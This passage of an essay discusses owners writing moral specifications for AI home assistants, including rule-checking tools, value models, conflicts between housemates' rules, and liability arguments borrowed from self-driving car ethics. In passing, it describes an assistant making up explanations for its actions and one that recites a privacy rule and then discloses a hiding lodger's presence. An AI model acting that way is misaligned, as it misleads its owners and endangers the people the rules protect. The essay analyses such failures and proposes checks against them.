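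On their last page, Zhong and colleagues suggest another check, which is to show the outcome with and without the ethical rules. Watson and colleagues' prototype lets users make the same comparison for their constitutions. If the two outcomes are identical, the owner learns that her rule made no difference in that case, which she couldn't learn from a paraphrase or a list of verdicts. But a bad rule can still look good compared with no rule. For example, an assistant that never calls the Hills will seem considerate compared with one that calls them daily.

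Comparing two readings of her own sentence would be more useful. "Don't pester my elderly neighbours" could forbid all calls to them or only unnecessary ones. Both readings forbid calls about parcels, but only the first forbids a call about the flood, so the software should show her the flood case and ask whether to call. Her answer takes a few seconds and rules out one of the readings. This works only if the software generates both readings, and a model with high confidence in a wrong one may not ask.

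None of the studies described here compared these checks with one another, so their relative value is open to debate. A paraphrase can cover a whole file, while the others show behaviour in a limited number of cases. An owner with half an hour could use them all.

She may also want to know why the assistant did something. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022) proposes that users ask a robot "Why A rather than B?" about its plans until they are satisfied. The software finds plans that satisfy an ethical principle, such as doing no harm, and uses them in its explanations. Users don't have to read code, and the explanations come from the same kind of calculation that produces the robot's plans.

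An assistant that runs on a language model will also answer such questions, but it may make up the reason, as the one planning the picnic did. Wang and colleagues left explanations out of their prompt system because earlier studies had found that such explanations could be inaccurate. If the woman wants to know why the assistant told her brother she wasn't available, she will learn more by changing one fact. She can ask what it would have said to her mother, and then have her mother ring the bell to check the answer.

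## What must a machine do to follow everyone's different specifications?

When the woman has her mother ring the bell, she is testing one assistant against one person's wishes. Its manufacturer has to make the same product work for many owners who want different things. If each machine obeys one person, a million different files are no harder to follow than a million copies of the same file, just as a million alarm clocks can ring at different times. The difficulties arise when owners use the same words in different senses, when their instructions depend on facts that a doorbell can't easily observe, and when several owners share a machine.

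### Reading the file

Parsing, which means splitting a file into its parts and working out how they fit together, is a solved problem for any formal language. A schema or similar grammar catches misspelt names, so the remaining job is to explain the errors well.

*LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) describes how eight people, including a lawyer, a philosopher and a doctor, wrote rules for robots and other systems in SLEEC, a language named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements it expresses. The first version of the software they used gave no useful warning when someone mistyped a name or forgot to define one. The writers often had to guess what was wrong, and they found the work "challenging and time-consuming". The new version completes words as people type and marks their errors. Programmers have had editors like this for decades, and the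 editors need no special features to handle moral rules.

### Agreeing on what the words mean

Suppose three owners each write "Never harm a visitor". One means physical injury, so her assistant may tell an old friend bluntly that he isn't welcome. Another counts humiliation as harm and would strongly object to that bluntness. The third thinks anyone who ends up worse off has been harmed, which might protect even a visiting salesman who loses his commission. Their specifications are identical, so a machine could not tell from them that it should treat the old friend differently in each house.

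A controlled vocabulary could give each sense of "harm" its own name, but somebody would have to write it. The researchers best placed to do so have not yet agreed on what more basic words mean. In *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values*, Morgan and Wyner examined 57 articles about software that reasons with values and found that "value" often had no explicit definition. The articles that did define it mostly used it to mean an abstract principle that guides behaviour.

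Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues also report in *An Ontology for Value Awareness Engineering* that value-aware AI, the field that designs such software, lacks a common language for basic concepts. Researchers use "norm" in several senses and disagree about whether a machine respects a value through its actions or through their results. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues propose a shared ontology, which is a formal list of concepts and the relations between them. They tested it by restating three earlier proposals in its terms, and had to add some new concepts each time. The ontology should help researchers compare their theories, but it can't be used to decide whether a doorbell should count humiliation as harm, because it treats values only as abstract concepts.

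The World Wide Web Consortium had a similar problem with emotions. In 2014 it published a markup language for labelling them, which software can use to annotate a recording, store what a sensor has detected or make a robot sound cheerful. Baggia, Pelachaud and colleagues (2014), in *Emotion Markup Language (EmotionML) 1.0*, considered any fixed list of emotions "doomed to failure", since even scientists can't agree on how many there are or what to call them. EmotionML therefore has no default list. Each document has to name the vocabulary it uses, as in this fragment:

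```
<emotion category-set="#big6">
  <category name="fear"/>
</emotion>
```

Here "big6" is a list containing anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. An author who needs "contempt" has to name another list or write one. W3C's *Vocabularies for EmotionML* (2014) is a public collection of lists, and authors are supposed to check it before making their own.

A moral language could work the same way. The three owners would name different vocabularies, so their assistants would at least have a sign that "harm" might mean something different in each file, which is much better than a misunderstanding nobody notices. But EmotionML makes explanations optional, so a vocabulary may be just a list of names. A moral vocabulary would need definitions, preferably with cases such as the unwelcome friend, and owners would have to read them before choosing. Manufacturers would also have to support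 each vocabulary their customers chose. Baggia and colleagues acknowledge this tension between flexibility and letting different products work together. If every owner wrote a private vocabulary, the shared language would be of little use.

### A formal model of values

*A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) represents each value as a diagram that becomes more specific towards the bottom, rather than as a flat list of words. Its example comes from uHelp, an app for finding help among people one knows, such as someone to lend chairs for a party. A community of single mothers wanted fairness to mean balanced give and take, so that nobody could keep asking for help without offering any. That rule would have been absurd for a community supporting older people, who usually need help and don't volunteer. Fairness there meant sharing the work evenly among the volunteers.

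In the diagram, "fairness" is at the top and these two interpretations are below it. The bottom level contains properties that software can check, such as how a member's requests for help compare with their offers. Each item has an importance from −1 (for something a person opposes) to 1. A general idea's importance is the average of its parts' importance.

To judge some behaviour, the software multiplies the importance of each property by how well the behaviour satisfies it, adds the results and divides by the number of properties. In one example, a property of importance 1 has a satisfaction of 0.5, and a property of importance 0.5 has a satisfaction of 0.9:

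```
(1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) / 2 = 0.475
```

To use this model, the woman with the headache would have to name her values, break each one into parts and say how much every part matters. Osman and d'Inverno admit that it is usually hard to get people to rate every item, or even to rank them. It can be easier with a short list. In *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* (2024), they mention three hospital doctors who all ranked four values from medical ethics, a subject they knew, in the same order: justice, avoiding harm, respect for patients' decisions, and doing good. But the woman would first have to decide whether white lies belong under honesty or kindness.

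She wouldn't write the properties at the bottom of the diagram, because Osman and d'Inverno leave that to engineers. This spares her the hardest technical work, but the engineers then decide what her values mean in practice, and they can get it wrong. The property for balanced give and take, as printed in *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, holds when requests divided by offers is greater than 1. A member who asks for help ten times and offers it twice passes with a score of 5, while one who offers ten times and asks twice fails. The single mothers wanted the opposite. This slip is in an illustration and doesn't affect the model, but an owner who had carefully rated fairness at 0.9 couldn't discover it from her ratings.

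### Recognising what the words refer to

A SLEEC rule can require a robot to open the curtains unless the user is underdressed, so the robot needs some way to tell whether the user is underdressed. In SLEEC, this kind of fact is a measure, which the system is assumed to be able to supply immediately. Osman and d'Inverno similarly assume that software can find out how well some behaviour satisfies a property. People who design rule languages can reasonably leave this work to others, but somebody has to do it. The nine projects described in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) have 233 rules and 219 measures, almost one new thing to detect for every rule.

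A doorbell can easily detect some facts, like the time or whether someone has pressed the button. It can recognise a courier fairly well, though it may mistake a friend for one. A visitor's feelings are harder to detect. In an invented example from the EmotionML standard, three devices observe the same person at the same moment. A camera detects excitement from the face, an infrared camera detects anger from the skin, and a wearable sensor detects excitement from the body. If the owner wrote "Be gentle with angry visitors", a doorbell with these readings could not tell whether the rule applied. Recognition has improved since the standard was published in 2014, but a person who is only cold can still look angry.

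EmotionML lets a device record how confident it is. This is more accurate than a plain yes or no, but it gives the owner another decision to make. She may be happy for the assistant to chat if it is 60 per cent sure that the caller is her mother, but she certainly won't want it to say that she is at home if it is only 60 per cent sure that the caller is *not* her violent former partner. A single confidence threshold would therefore not suit all her rules.

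Errors also accumulate when a rule depends on several facts. The woman's rule against misleading people had five exceptions. Suppose the assistant has to judge one fact for each and is right 95 per cent of the time, with each mistake independent of the others. The chance that it gets all five right is:

```
0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77
```

It would be wrong about something in nearly a quarter of cases, though many of these mistakes wouldn't change its answer. It also needs some facts that a camera at the door can't show, such as her promise to a friend to keep quiet about the spare room. The assistant will never apply the relevant exception unless it heard the promise or she remembers to mention it.

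### Finding contradictions

Software is much better at finding rules that conflict with each other. SLEEC suits this work because its rules have a fixed form and still look almost like English. This one is for a robot that helps people dress:

```
when OpenCurtainRequest then OpenCurtain within 30 minutes unless underDressed
```

The capitalized names are events. The robot has 30 minutes to open the curtains after someone asks. The word "unless" introduces an exception that depends on a measure.

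Feng and colleagues check such rules using satisfiability checking, which tests whether a set of statements can all be true together. Their software translates the rules into logic, adds a statement that depends on the problem it is looking for, and searches for a sequence of events that would make all the statements true.

To look for a conflict, the software assumes that something has triggered a particular rule. Suppose one rule requires the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes if a fully dressed person asks, and another forbids it to open them for 40 minutes after any request. Once the software assumes that a fully dressed person has asked, it finds no sequence of events that satisfies both rules, so it reports a conflict and highlights the parts of the rules responsible.

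To test whether a rule is redundant, the software checks whether the robot could break it while obeying all the others. If not, the rule is unnecessary. For example, suppose the robot must give a signal as soon as a dressed person asks, and must open the curtains within 20 minutes of the signal. A rule that it must open them within 30 minutes of the request then adds nothing. If someone changes the 20 minutes to 40, the 30-minute rule matters again.

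A redundant rule does no harm at first, but it makes later changes risky. An owner who relaxes one rule may forget that another, stricter one still covers the same case. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) recommends leaving redundancies until last, partly because resolving conflicts can affect them.

Some conflicts arise only at certain times. Suppose the robot must open the curtains within 40 minutes of calling for help, but must keep them closed for 30 minutes after a request. Few people would notice from reading these two rules that they can conflict. If the robot calls for help at noon and someone makes a request at 12.10, the curtains must stay closed until 12.40, which is also the robot's deadline for opening them. If the request had come at 12.05, the robot would have had five minutes to spare.

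People do seem to miss such problems, judging by the nine projects, which included a care robot, a system that monitors drivers' attention and a drone that detects tree diseases. Feng and colleagues report 62 problems in the 233 rules, or about one for every four rules. Kolyakov and colleagues report only 40 in a set of 233 rules and don't explain the difference. Either number is high, given that the people who wrote the rules had already met to review and agree on them.

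Those eight people were an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers. They all co-wrote the paper, but none of them had developed the checking method. An owner writing alone would have less expertise and nobody to review her work. But a doorbell needs fewer rules than a care robot and hardly any deadlines, so her rate of mistakes could be higher or lower than theirs.

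She would also have to understand the software's findings. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) reports that an older checker's results are hard to interpret without technical training, and proposes using language models to help. Kolyakov and colleagues simplified their own software's reports by leaving out irrelevant facts. A philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer all resolved problems faster with the new reports. Four professionals are weak evidence about the general public, but leaving out irrelevant facts is unlikely to hurt.

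The method's main limitation is that it treats words as labels. If one rule forbids opening the door to a "stranger" and another calls for welcoming a "newNeighbour", it will find no conflict until someone states that new neighbours are strangers. People must therefore still agree on what the words mean, particularly when two people have written the rules.

### Filling the gaps

Feng and colleagues' software can also look for gaps. The person writing the rules describes something that must not happen, and the software searches for a way it could happen without breaking any rule. If the woman entered "My nephew is hurt and nobody wakes me", the software might return a sequence in which he rings the bell with a cut hand and the assistant takes a message. She would see at once which rule was missing. But she would have to think of the accident first, and if she can do that, she can usually write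 the rule. The search is most useful when she wrongly thinks her existing rules cover the accident.

Once it has found a gap, software can always fill it with something. Osman and d'Inverno's model does so by arithmetic. Suppose the woman rates honesty at 0.8 and divides it into saying nothing false, which she rates at 1, and correcting false impressions, which she leaves blank. Because the rating for honesty has to be the average of its two parts, the software can calculate the missing number:

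```
0.8 × 2 − 1 = 0.6
```

The assistant now treats correcting false impressions as moderately important, although she may never have thought about it. If she had rated honesty at 0.9 and saying nothing false at 0.5, the same calculation would give 1.3, which is above the top of the scale. She would have to change one of the ratings, even if she meant both.

A machine can also choose extra rules from a list of candidates. *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2023) describes software that picks the set of rules that best fits a decision-maker's values, leaving out any that are incompatible or redundant. In the paper's running example, people find rubbish in their path. The candidate rules would permit them to kick it aside, require them to clean it up, or require them to clean up all the rubbish they see. The software can choose only one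 of these, because any two would be incompatible or redundant. The resulting set is consistent, but somebody has to propose the candidates. If nobody has suggested leaving dangerous rubbish for a professional, the software can't choose that.

A language model has no such restriction. It can fill almost any gap with a plausible rule, such as the age at which a neighbour counts as elderly. It is therefore the most capable of these methods, but its guesses are also the hardest to predict. A sensible assistant would list the gaps it had filled and show the owner those that had affected someone, so that she could correct the rule about the Hills before the next street party.

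### Two people, one assistant

Suppose the woman takes in a lodger, Ruth, who also writes a file for the assistant. The woman requires the assistant to tell visiting relatives the truth, but Ruth forbids it to disclose anything about anyone in the household. The woman's brother comes to the door and asks whether his sister is in.

The files may not conflict at all. If the woman only meant that the assistant must tell relatives nothing false, it can decline to answer and satisfy both of them. But after two years of silence she wants her brother to get an answer. In the style of SLEEC, the rules would then look like this:

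```
R1: when VisitorAsks and isRelative then TellWhereabouts
R2: when VisitorAsks then not Disclose
R3: when TellWhereabouts then Disclose
```

The woman wrote R1 and Ruth wrote R2. A satisfiability check will find that the assistant can never carry out R1 without breaking another rule. It finds this only because of R3, which neither woman wrote. Without R3, the software would treat "TellWhereabouts" and "Disclose" as unrelated labels and accept the two files as compatible. A manufacturer could supply R3 and many similar rules, or have a language model suggest them.

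Ruth has a reason for her rule. Her father keeps looking for her, and she doesn't want him to find her. He is a visiting relative too, so the woman's rule would have the assistant tell him where Ruth is. Here is what five ways of settling the conflict would do for the two men:

| Method | The woman's brother asks if she is in | Ruth's father asks if Ruth is in |
|---|---|---|
| Priority for the woman's file | He gets the truth | He gets the truth |
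| Priority for Ruth's file | He gets no answer | He gets no answer |
| Strictest rule on disclosure | He gets no answer | He gets no answer |
| Negotiation: each decides about herself | He gets the truth | He gets no answer |
| Asking when the visitor arrives | It depends on who replies, and when | It depends on who replies, and when |

The simplest method is to rank the people and follow the highest-ranked person's specification, which gives an answer immediately. A company might rank the account holder first, since she bought the assistant. In this house, that would reveal Ruth's whereabouts to the person she is hiding from. Serramia and colleagues' software would not avoid the problem, because it uses a policymaker's values to decide which rules to keep, and two adults sharing a home may disagree about who the policymaker should be.

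Following the strictest rule protects Ruth without ranking the two women. This works well when everyone's rules are prohibitions, since the assistant can obey them all by doing less, but badly when somebody wants it to do something. If an ambulance takes the woman to hospital and her mother comes to the door, the assistant will refuse to tell her mother where she is. New lodgers can also add restrictions but can't remove existing ones.

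Negotiation gives the best result here, because the women can agree that each will decide what the assistant says about her. Software might try to negotiate for them. Osman and d'Inverno mention negotiation, argumentation and social choice methods such as voting as ways to combine individual values, but they leave how a group reaches agreement to future work.

Averaging the women's ratings would not produce this agreement. Suppose the woman rates truthfulness to relatives 0.9 and secrecy 0.1, and Ruth gives the opposite ratings. Both averages are 0.5, so the software has no reason to prefer either value. Reaching the agreement requires knowing that each woman cares mainly about information concerning herself, which neither put in her file. The agreement would also leave unsettled how to answer if the brother asks whether anybody is home when only Ruth is, since a truthful answer would disclose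 something about her.

Asking them at the time is attractive because they may know things the assistant doesn't. But the woman may be asleep, and Ruth may be on a train. The visitor can also guess from a pause that the assistant is consulting somebody in the house. SLEEC uses the word "otherwise" to specify what to do if the first response fails, so the assistant could wait 20 seconds for a reply and then take a message. That limits the delay, but if nobody answers, the result is the same as under the strictest rule.

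The software would do better to ask when Ruth adds her file. It could find the conflict, show both women the visits from the brother and the father, and have them agree on an answer to each before anyone rings. They would still need a fallback for cases they had not discussed, and society may limit what they can agree to. Refusing to disclose anything is a reasonable fallback for a doorbell, except in emergencies.

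### Acting on the specification

Once the assistant has a consistent set of rules and knows the relevant facts, working out what the rules require is the easy part. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) shows how to translate SLEEC rules into classical logic, so that a robot can derive its obligations from the rules and its observations. Wrong observations will lead it to wrong obligations. An assistant that mistakes Ruth's father for the woman's brother could reason correctly from its rules and still wrongly conclude that it must answer him.

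A machine may also understand a specification and still not comply with it. An assistant built on a language model might recite Ruth's rule and then tell her father that she is in the bath. A separate program could check each reply against the assistant's obligations before her father hears it. This should catch a reply that names Ruth. It would be less likely to catch "She can't come to the door just now", which doesn't name her but still tells him she is there.

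## Is it fair to ask this of individuals, and who answers for mistakes?

Suppose Ruth's father hears "She can't come to the door just now", realises that she is at home and forces his way in. Ruth had forbidden the assistant to disclose anything, so the manufacturer would have to explain why it revealed that she was there. But if she had picked that sentence herself from a list of polite refusals, without noticing what it gives away, the manufacturer could reply that its product had done as she asked. People who write their own rules may therefore take on the blame for the machine's mistakes as well as gaining control over it.

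Philosophers and lawyers have argued about this mainly for self-driving cars, and about whose lives the cars should protect in an unavoidable crash. A doorbell can do less harm than a car, so some of their arguments apply to it better than others.

### The owner's authority

In Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014), the philosopher Jason Millar imagines a car approaching a narrow tunnel on a mountain road. A child runs out, trips and blocks the entrance. The car can hit the child, or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. Millar mainly asks who should decide what the car does. He argues that this is an end-of-life decision for the passenger, like a cancer patient's choice about chemotherapy. Engineers who make that decision for every passenger are therefore paternalistic, like doctors who impose a treatment on a patient, and Millar calls this "paternalism by design".

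He also thinks the case has no right answer that an engineer could look up. A very old driver might always give up her life for a child, and a devoted animal lover might hit the wall to spare a deer. Knowing how to build the car gives engineers no authority to overrule either of them. There are also reasons to distrust engineers' choices. Wernaart (2020) points out in *Developing a roadmap for the moral programming of smart technology* that engineers tend to be a fairly uniform group, whose stereotypes may end up in the product, and that they usually have to serve their employer's interests.

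The comparison with medicine fits only part of the tunnel case. A patient who refuses chemotherapy risks only her own life, but in the tunnel the child's life is also at stake, and no hospital lets one patient decide whether another lives. Millar's argument is most convincing where owners bear the consequences themselves. It supports the right of the woman with the headache to decide who may wake her, but gives her less authority over whether her mother hears a comforting lie, because the assistant would be deceiving her mother.

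In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bracanović makes a similar point about consent. He can assume that the man who delivers his pizza agrees to bring it, but not that the man agrees to be run over so that Bracanović's car can avoid a truck. People outside the car have no say in its settings. The same problem arises when a machine could help someone. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) asked whether a robot should hurry to help a stranger if this would delay its owner's tasks, and whether that should be "an owner-specified setting". An injured stranger is unlikely to want the robot's help to depend on the owner's choice.

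Autonomy doesn't always require a personal setting. Santoni de Sio and Fossa say it includes the opportunity to influence transport policy as well as control over one's own driving decisions. On this view, someone who votes on a common rule for all cars exercises autonomy even if she loses.

Millar doesn't want to ask drivers about everything. Doctors seek consent only when a decision is serious enough to need it, and he wants car designers to make a similar judgment. His argument therefore supports asking the woman a few important questions, which is much less than asking her to write down her whole morality.

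### A dial for selfishness

*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) examines how the law might treat a car that left the choice to its passenger. The imaginary knob has three settings. In altruistic mode the car sacrifices its passengers to save other people, and in egoistic mode it sacrifices other people to save its passengers. In impartial mode it counts every life equally and minimises deaths. Passengers could change the setting to suit the journey, for instance when they had a child on board.

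Real crashes involve probabilities, so Contissa and colleagues also describe a continuous dial, numbered from 0 to 1. The number is the weight of the passenger's life, and whatever remains is the weight of anyone else's. A passenger who chooses 0.6 gives other people 0.4, and so values his own life one and a half times as much as a stranger's. Suppose that swerving has a 50 per cent chance of killing him, while staying on course has a 90 per cent chance of killing a pedestrian. The car multiplies each weight by the probability of death and takes the option with the lower result:

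```
swerve:          0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30
stay on course:  0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36
```

The car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk were 70 per cent, the second result would be 0.28 and the car would stay on course, but an impartial passenger's car would still swerve.

Ordinary people could set the dial in a second, but few could say what they had agreed to, because its effects are hard to foresee. Any simple setting for a complicated choice has this weakness. Suppose the pedestrian is certain to die if the car stays on course, and the passenger has a 10 per cent chance of dying if it swerves. With the dial at 0.90, the car swerves. At 0.95, it stays on course and kills the pedestrian. The change comes at about 0.91, and a passenger who nudged the dial past that point because he values safety may never have pictured such a case.

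### Who is liable?

Contissa and colleagues compare the dial's user with a human driver and with a programmer who fixes the car's behaviour in advance. Much depends on the defence of necessity. It can excuse someone who harms another person to escape serious bodily danger, provided that they did not cause the danger, had no other way out and acted in proportion to it. The table shows how they think the law would view a car that saves its passenger and kills several pedestrians:

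| Who made the choice | When | Was their own life at stake? | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human driver | During the emergency | Yes | Necessity can excuse the driver |
| The manufacturer's programmer | In advance | No | No legal system could justify the choice |
| A passenger, using the dial | In advance | Yes | Necessity may excuse the passenger from punishment, but not necessarily from paying compensation |

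The passenger is in a better position than the programmer because he is the one in danger. When his life is not at stake, as when the car must hit either several pedestrians or one passer-by, Contissa and colleagues think his setting should make no difference and the car should minimise deaths.

This protection has limits. If a passenger values his life at 99 times a stranger's, and his car kills somebody to spare him a 2 per cent risk, Contissa and colleagues doubt that necessity would excuse him. They leave it to lawmakers or courts to decide how selfish a setting may be. They also cite the philosopher Patrick Lin, who called adjustable ethics settings a "terrible idea" in the title of a 2014 article, for the view that if a dial allows an illegal choice, its maker is liable as well as the passenger. So a manufacturer can't escape liability just by adding a dial, and the passenger takes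 on liability he would not have had with fixed settings.

The dial's setting is also evidence against the person who set it, because it records what he chose. A driver who swerves in panic can say he had no time to think, but someone who set a dial at leisure can't. Similarly, people in Chen and Xie's trolley experiment were less forgiving of engineers who had decided in advance than of a repairman at the lever.

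Contissa and colleagues apply general legal principles to cars that nobody had built, and they cite no court decisions, so their conclusions are informed predictions. Their main reason for treating the car's owner leniently is necessity, which the woman could seldom plead because her life is hardly ever in danger when her assistant misleads somebody at the front door. If one of her rules hurts a visitor, it matters more whether she could have foreseen the harm.

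An owner often could not have foreseen what her assistant would do. Allen and colleagues observe that hundreds of engineers may contribute to one machine, and that no single person or group may fully understand how it will respond to new situations. An owner knows much less about the machine than its engineers do. Suppose a woman writes "Tell callers the truth" in March. In June, a friend who has left her husband moves into the spare room, and when the husband calls, the assistant tells him she is there. The woman wrote the rule before there was a friend to protect. The manufacturer can't foresee this friend either, but it sells to many thousands of households and can be sure that some of them will shelter someone. It should have made the assistant ask before revealing a guest's whereabouts.

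If people are responsible for what they can foresee, then the woman should answer for rules whose effects are plain from their wording, such as an instruction to insult her neighbour. The manufacturer should answer for how the assistant interprets her rules and for dangers that it can predict better than she can. Even when nobody deserves blame, someone may have to compensate the victim, which is the purpose of insurance. Contissa and colleagues expect passengers who choose selfish settings to pay higher premiums. This would discourage selfishness, but rich passengers could afford the premiums more easily than poor ones.

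### One setting for everyone?

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 that nobody should have a personal ethics setting in their self-driving car, because everyone would be safer with a single compulsory one. They believe that personal settings create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person gains by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but everyone ends up worse off than if they had all cooperated.

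Their example, as Pan (2022), in *Autonomous cars*, presents it, has three people in two cars, so one person is travelling alone. The people in one of the cars must die. If both cars minimise deaths, the person travelling alone always dies. If each car protects its own passengers, chance decides, and on average 1.5 people die. One of the three, Johanna, is equally likely to be in any of the seats. The table gives her risk of death, assuming that chance also decides whenever the two cars' settings conflict:

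| | The other car minimises deaths | The other car protects its own passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Johanna's car minimises deaths | 1 in 3 | 2 in 3 |
| Johanna's car protects its own passengers | 1 in 6 | 1 in 2 |

Whatever the other car does, Johanna is safer with the selfish setting. Everyone else can reason the same way, so they all end up in the bottom right corner, with a risk of 1 in 2 when they could have had 1 in 3. According to Bracanović, Gogoll and Müller expect even well-meaning people to switch to the selfish setting once they realise that selfish drivers are taking advantage of them. Gogoll and Müller want the government to prescribe one rule for all cars, which is to minimise the harm to everyone affected.

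The argument assumes that people care mostly about their own survival. In either column, the selfish setting lowers Johanna's risk by one in six but adds, on average, a third of a death among the other two people. If she values a stranger's life at more than half of her own, she will prefer to minimise deaths whatever the other car does, and there is no dilemma. The passenger who set his dial to 0.6 would meet this condition.

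Many people might put their own safety first. Bracanović cites a poll in which 64 per cent of participants said they would sacrifice even a child to save themselves. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, reports a series of online studies in which people generally approved of cars that minimise deaths but would rather ride in one that protects its passengers. These were answers to imaginary cases, and more than a third of the poll's participants did not say they would sacrifice a child, but the temptation that worries Gogoll and Müller seems to be real.

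A second assumption is that Johanna is equally likely to be in any seat. Someone who always drives alone would die in every such crash under the compulsory rule, but in only half of them if all cars were selfish, so the rule would not be in that person's interest. Gogoll and Müller derive the rule from an imaginary contract, so they might reply that people should judge it without knowing how often they will travel alone. That is a good argument about fairness, but it is no longer based on each driver's own advantage.

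The public might also reject the rule. Contissa and colleagues report that most people in the surveys disapproved of a law requiring self-driving cars to minimise deaths. If such a law led people to keep driving themselves, it could cause more deaths than it prevented.

Minimising harm can also mean different things. Contissa and colleagues discuss a car that can continue, with a 90 per cent chance of killing one pedestrian, or swerve, with a 60 per cent chance of killing each of three passers-by. Continuing causes fewer deaths on average (0.9 against 1.8). But under a rule that the philosopher Derek Leben based on Rawls's work, the car would swerve, because the rule protects whoever would face the greatest risk. Contissa and colleagues find this counterintuitive, and most people would probably agree, but a government would still have to choose between the rules. Holding a poll wouldn't remove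 the need for moral decisions. Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that someone must first decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them.

A German ethics commission appointed by the transport minister warned in 2017 against offsetting human lives against each other, and thought it paternalistic for the state to prescribe a correct choice in such emergencies. Germany's law on autonomous driving followed in 2021, and Kirchmair (2023) describes its "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*. Kirchmair and Norbert Paulo insist that "we the people have to decide" in a book that Hölzer (2025) reviews in *Enter Technico*.

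Bracanović would give self-driving cars no rules for choosing one life over another. An assistant at the door can't avoid choosing so easily, because when the woman's mother asks whether her daughter is in, she can infer something even from silence.

Some of the woman's rules do create a dilemma like Johanna's. Every owner would benefit from an assistant that can say "She's out" convincingly when she is in. But if most assistants did this, callers would stop believing them even when they told the truth. A common rule against lying would protect everyone's credibility. Wernaart reaches a similar conclusion about Sylvia, an imaginary shopping chatbot that might hide the good points of less sustainable products to steer customers towards greener ones. Since lying machines could affect anybody, Wernaart wants lawmakers to decide whether to allow them. The woman's rule about waking her for her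 nephew doesn't affect other people's trust, so there is no such reason to let someone else decide it.

### Unequal skill and doubtful consent

Only about a third of adults reached the level of problem solving that the woman's honesty rule seems to require. If the law held all owners to the wording of their files, the other roughly two-thirds would have to sign rules whose effects they couldn't foresee or accept the manufacturer's moral defaults. Only the more capable owners could then rely on having an assistant that followed their own morals.

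Asking people to specify their own morality can be fair, since many would be happy with a decent default. It becomes unfair if they can't change a default that suits them badly, or if the company treats their silence as a decision, because someone who has never opened the settings screen hasn't agreed to what is on it.

Solove (2013), in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, criticises a similar arrangement in privacy law. The law gives people rights over their personal data and leaves them to weigh the pros and cons of sharing it. Once they agree, almost any use becomes legitimate. Solove thinks this is a necessary part of privacy law but does not give people meaningful control. Schneier (2013), in *The Problems with Managing Privacy by Asking and Giving Consent*, quotes Solove as saying that the approach is meant to be neutral about whether a practice is good or bad, so only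 people's consent matters.

A moral file could protect a manufacturer in the same way. However badly the assistant behaved, the company could point to a box that the owner had ticked. Solove's view that privacy harms are better assessed cumulatively than person by person also applies to moral files. One assistant that tells a white lie does little damage, but no owner can see from her own settings what happens when millions of assistants do it.

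The parallel fails in two ways. People who consent to the use of their data decide what a company may do to them, whereas the woman decides what a machine may do to others. She could not consent on her mother's behalf even if she understood every consequence, so Solove's objection understates the problem here. But she may find out about mistakes sooner, because her mother can call to complain, while someone whose data reaches an unknown company may never find out.

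Solove doesn't conclude that governments should decide everything, because paternalistic measures deny people's freedom even more directly. His later paper *Murky Consent* (2023) proposes that doubtful consent should give companies only a weak, restricted licence, with firm limits on harmful uses. Under a similar rule for moral files, the woman's settings would permit her assistant to act within limits, and the manufacturer would remain responsible for keeping it within them.

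### Three ways to divide the work

An owner could write all the rules, choose among profiles that others have written, or add personal rules to a minimum that applies to everyone. These arrangements treat owners and visitors quite differently:

| | What an owner with little time gets | What protects visitors | Who should answer for a harmful rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner writes everything | The manufacturer's defaults | Only the owner's own rules | The owner, where she could foresee the harm |
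| The owner chooses a profile | A complete set of rules in a few minutes | Whatever the profile's author included | Mainly the profile's author |
| Everyone shares a minimum and owners add to it | The minimum and some defaults | The minimum, at every door | The owner for her additions, and the manufacturer if they override the minimum |

Full authorship gives the most freedom to people who are good at writing rules, but it makes the least skilled owners responsible for the most and leaves visitors dependent on whoever owns the door.

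Profiles let more experienced people do the writing. A church, a consumer group or a charity for the victims of domestic violence could write one and improve it as reports of failures came in, which no single household could do. An owner would need to trust the organisation rather than understand each rule. The organisation should accept responsibility for its rules, because otherwise owners would be blamed for text they had never read. Profiles serve people with unusual views less well, and they protect visitors only if the organisation considered visitors when writing the rules.

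A shared minimum protects visitors directly. Wernaart's division of authority, which builds on Millar's work, is one way to decide what that minimum should cover. Engineers decide matters that hardly anyone cares about, users decide what mainly affects themselves, and lawmakers decide what affects society. Wernaart admits that small and serious matters can be hard to tell apart, and that many small choices may add up to a serious one. Owners who disagree with the minimum would still have to obey it, as they do other laws, so it matters that they can help change it.

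The minimum would have to be short, or it would turn into the compulsory setting that many people reject. It would also need careful wording. A rule that assistants must never say anything false would protect callers' trust in them, but it would stop the woman's assistant from telling a violent husband that her friend had left town. Refusing to answer would keep the friend safe only if assistants everywhere routinely refused such questions.
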